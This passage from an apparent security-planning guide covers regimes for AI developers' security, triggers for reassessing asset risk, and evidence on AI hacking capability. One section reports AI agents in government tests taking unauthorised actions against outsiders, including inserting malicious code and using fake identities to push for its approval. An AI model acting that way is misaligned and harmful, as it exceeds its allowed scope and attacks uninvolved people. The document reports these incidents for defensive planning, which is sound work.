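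Mitch and colleagues also recommend that requirements be proportionate to an organisation's risk and its ability to carry them out. Small health care providers, for example, struggled to complete the risk assessments that HIPAA requires. A funder that sends a ten-person charity a questionnaire written for a hospital will probably get poor answers.

Of the study's options for AI developers, mandatory government standards would provide the most security but impose the heaviest burden, while self-regulation would provide the least security and impose the lightest burden. A mandatory regime could include inspections, break-in tests by government specialists and protection for whistleblowers. Such a regime is more practical for AI than for health care, because only a few companies build the most advanced models, while HIPAA covers more than a million organisations.

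Mitch and colleagues could not say which regime protects best, because little public data exists on how secure organisations under each regime are. They also interviewed few current employees of AI companies. They point out that, unlike nuclear power, AI offers little precedent for how a company's security failure could cause major harm to society, so the choice of regime depends on how dangerous policymakers believe the models are. But the failures of self-assessment in health care and defence are a good reason to check an AI company's security claims independently, whichever regime a government chooses.

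### When to rate the assets again

A yearly review is too slow for some changes. An organisation should rate the affected assets again when:

- it acquires a new kind of asset, such as a pathogen dataset or access to an unreleased AI model;
- it takes on a new partner or supplier, or starts work in another country, where different laws apply and different attackers may be interested;
- it has an incident, or a similar organisation does;
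- it grows so much that staff no longer know everyone who has access;
- its likely attackers gain new abilities or a new reason to attack.

The new rating can be lower, for example after an institute publishes a report. Long projects also change without any obvious event, so Atanda and colleagues have researchers repeat their assessment during the work and at the end.

A change in attackers is the easiest trigger to miss because nothing inside the organisation looks different, and it is currently the most pressing. NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (December 2026) that progress in AI changes every organisation's risk calculation. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that NCSC advises treating any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

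### AI agents that attacked outsiders

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, discovered that one of its risk decisions was out of date. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking test that the institute ran 122 times on AI agents, models that act by themselves over many steps. The agents had internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters.

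Agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations across ten runs. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval, but the human reviewer refused. AISI noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour. It has found no resulting harm.

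AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models, and admits that it did not reconsider this quickly enough as models improved. It paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that the institute could resume most of the work by 1 October.

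OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and in the same month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

These incidents make it harder to judge who might want an organisation's assets. A human attacker usually chooses a target for a reason, but an agent with a difficult task may attack any organisation that seems to offer a way to finish it. AISI cautions that it saw only a small number of events, under unusual conditions, and no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. Ordinary precautions also worked, including human review and opening suspicious code only on an isolated system.

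### How far AI strengthens attackers

To track progress, AISI estimates the length of hacking task that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. The change raises the implied growth from about 2.8 times a year to about 5.9 times. Two models released in April then did much better than either trend predicted. The estimates for the newest models are very uncertain, because AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more and the models completed nearly all of them.

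AISI also builds simulated company networks for models to attack. It spent five months on the hardest, Zero Energy, and did not expect any model released in 2026 to break into it. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards against hacking switched off, succeeded in every run they completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

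The simulation was easier than a real attack in some ways. It had automatic protection, but nobody watched for intruders or responded to them. A network fault also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and the models had only one narrow goal. Peter Haigh, NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team.

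In other ways the test may understate the danger. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", and Haigh thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The network also had no staff to trick and no cloud logins to steal. The result is therefore weak evidence of the risk to a charity that works entirely in Gmail or Microsoft 365, where attackers are most likely to get in by those two routes. The Jakarta Post also mentions recent real-world AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

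The prices are well within the budgets of RAND's lowest attacker classes. An amateur (OC1) with $1,000 could pay for five typical runs, and a professional (OC2) with $10,000 could pay for 59. If each run had a 2 per cent chance of success and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one success in 59 runs would be 70 per cent. The real figure would probably be lower, because every run would meet the same defences and someone might notice the earlier attempts. The price also excludes the skill needed to set up the attack.

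An AI model can give an amateur technical skill and patience, but not the other things that define a higher class of attacker, such as an employee's access, a team that can enter a building or a state's legal protection. An amateur with an unrestricted model might therefore manage some technical attacks that RAND would expect from OC2 or OC3, while remaining OC1 in other respects. This is a judgement, because AISI did not measure how much its models would help a human attacker.

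Much depends on whether amateurs can get an unrestricted model. The public versions of the OpenAI models have safeguards, but anyone can remove them from an open-weight model. In mid-2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open models four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Open models can also be cheap to run. A long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models in the comparison, $46 with the best open model and $1.19 with another open model that didn't get as far.

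If the same lag applied to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, an open model would match it between January and April 2027. That estimate may be too early. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, beat the best open model in AISI's comparison. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the latest closed models.

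Until better evidence exists, an organisation can reasonably plan for technical attacks one class above the attacker it would otherwise expect. It need not adopt every protection at the next level. For example, the charity that planned for OC2 now has reason to let attackers reach fewer of its systems and to update the reachable ones faster, but it has no new reason to vet its volunteers for spies.

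Familiar weaknesses still matter most. ITPro reports that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways: flaws in public-facing software, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or attacks on remote access. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* summarises Haigh's advice, which includes passkeys, tested backups, practised incident response and a known owner for every connected system.

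He also wants organisations to deal with software flaws within hours, while Cyber Essentials allows 14 days for serious ones. A charity with no technical staff can't watch for new flaws all day, but it can turn on automatic updates everywhere and disconnect any system that no longer receives them.
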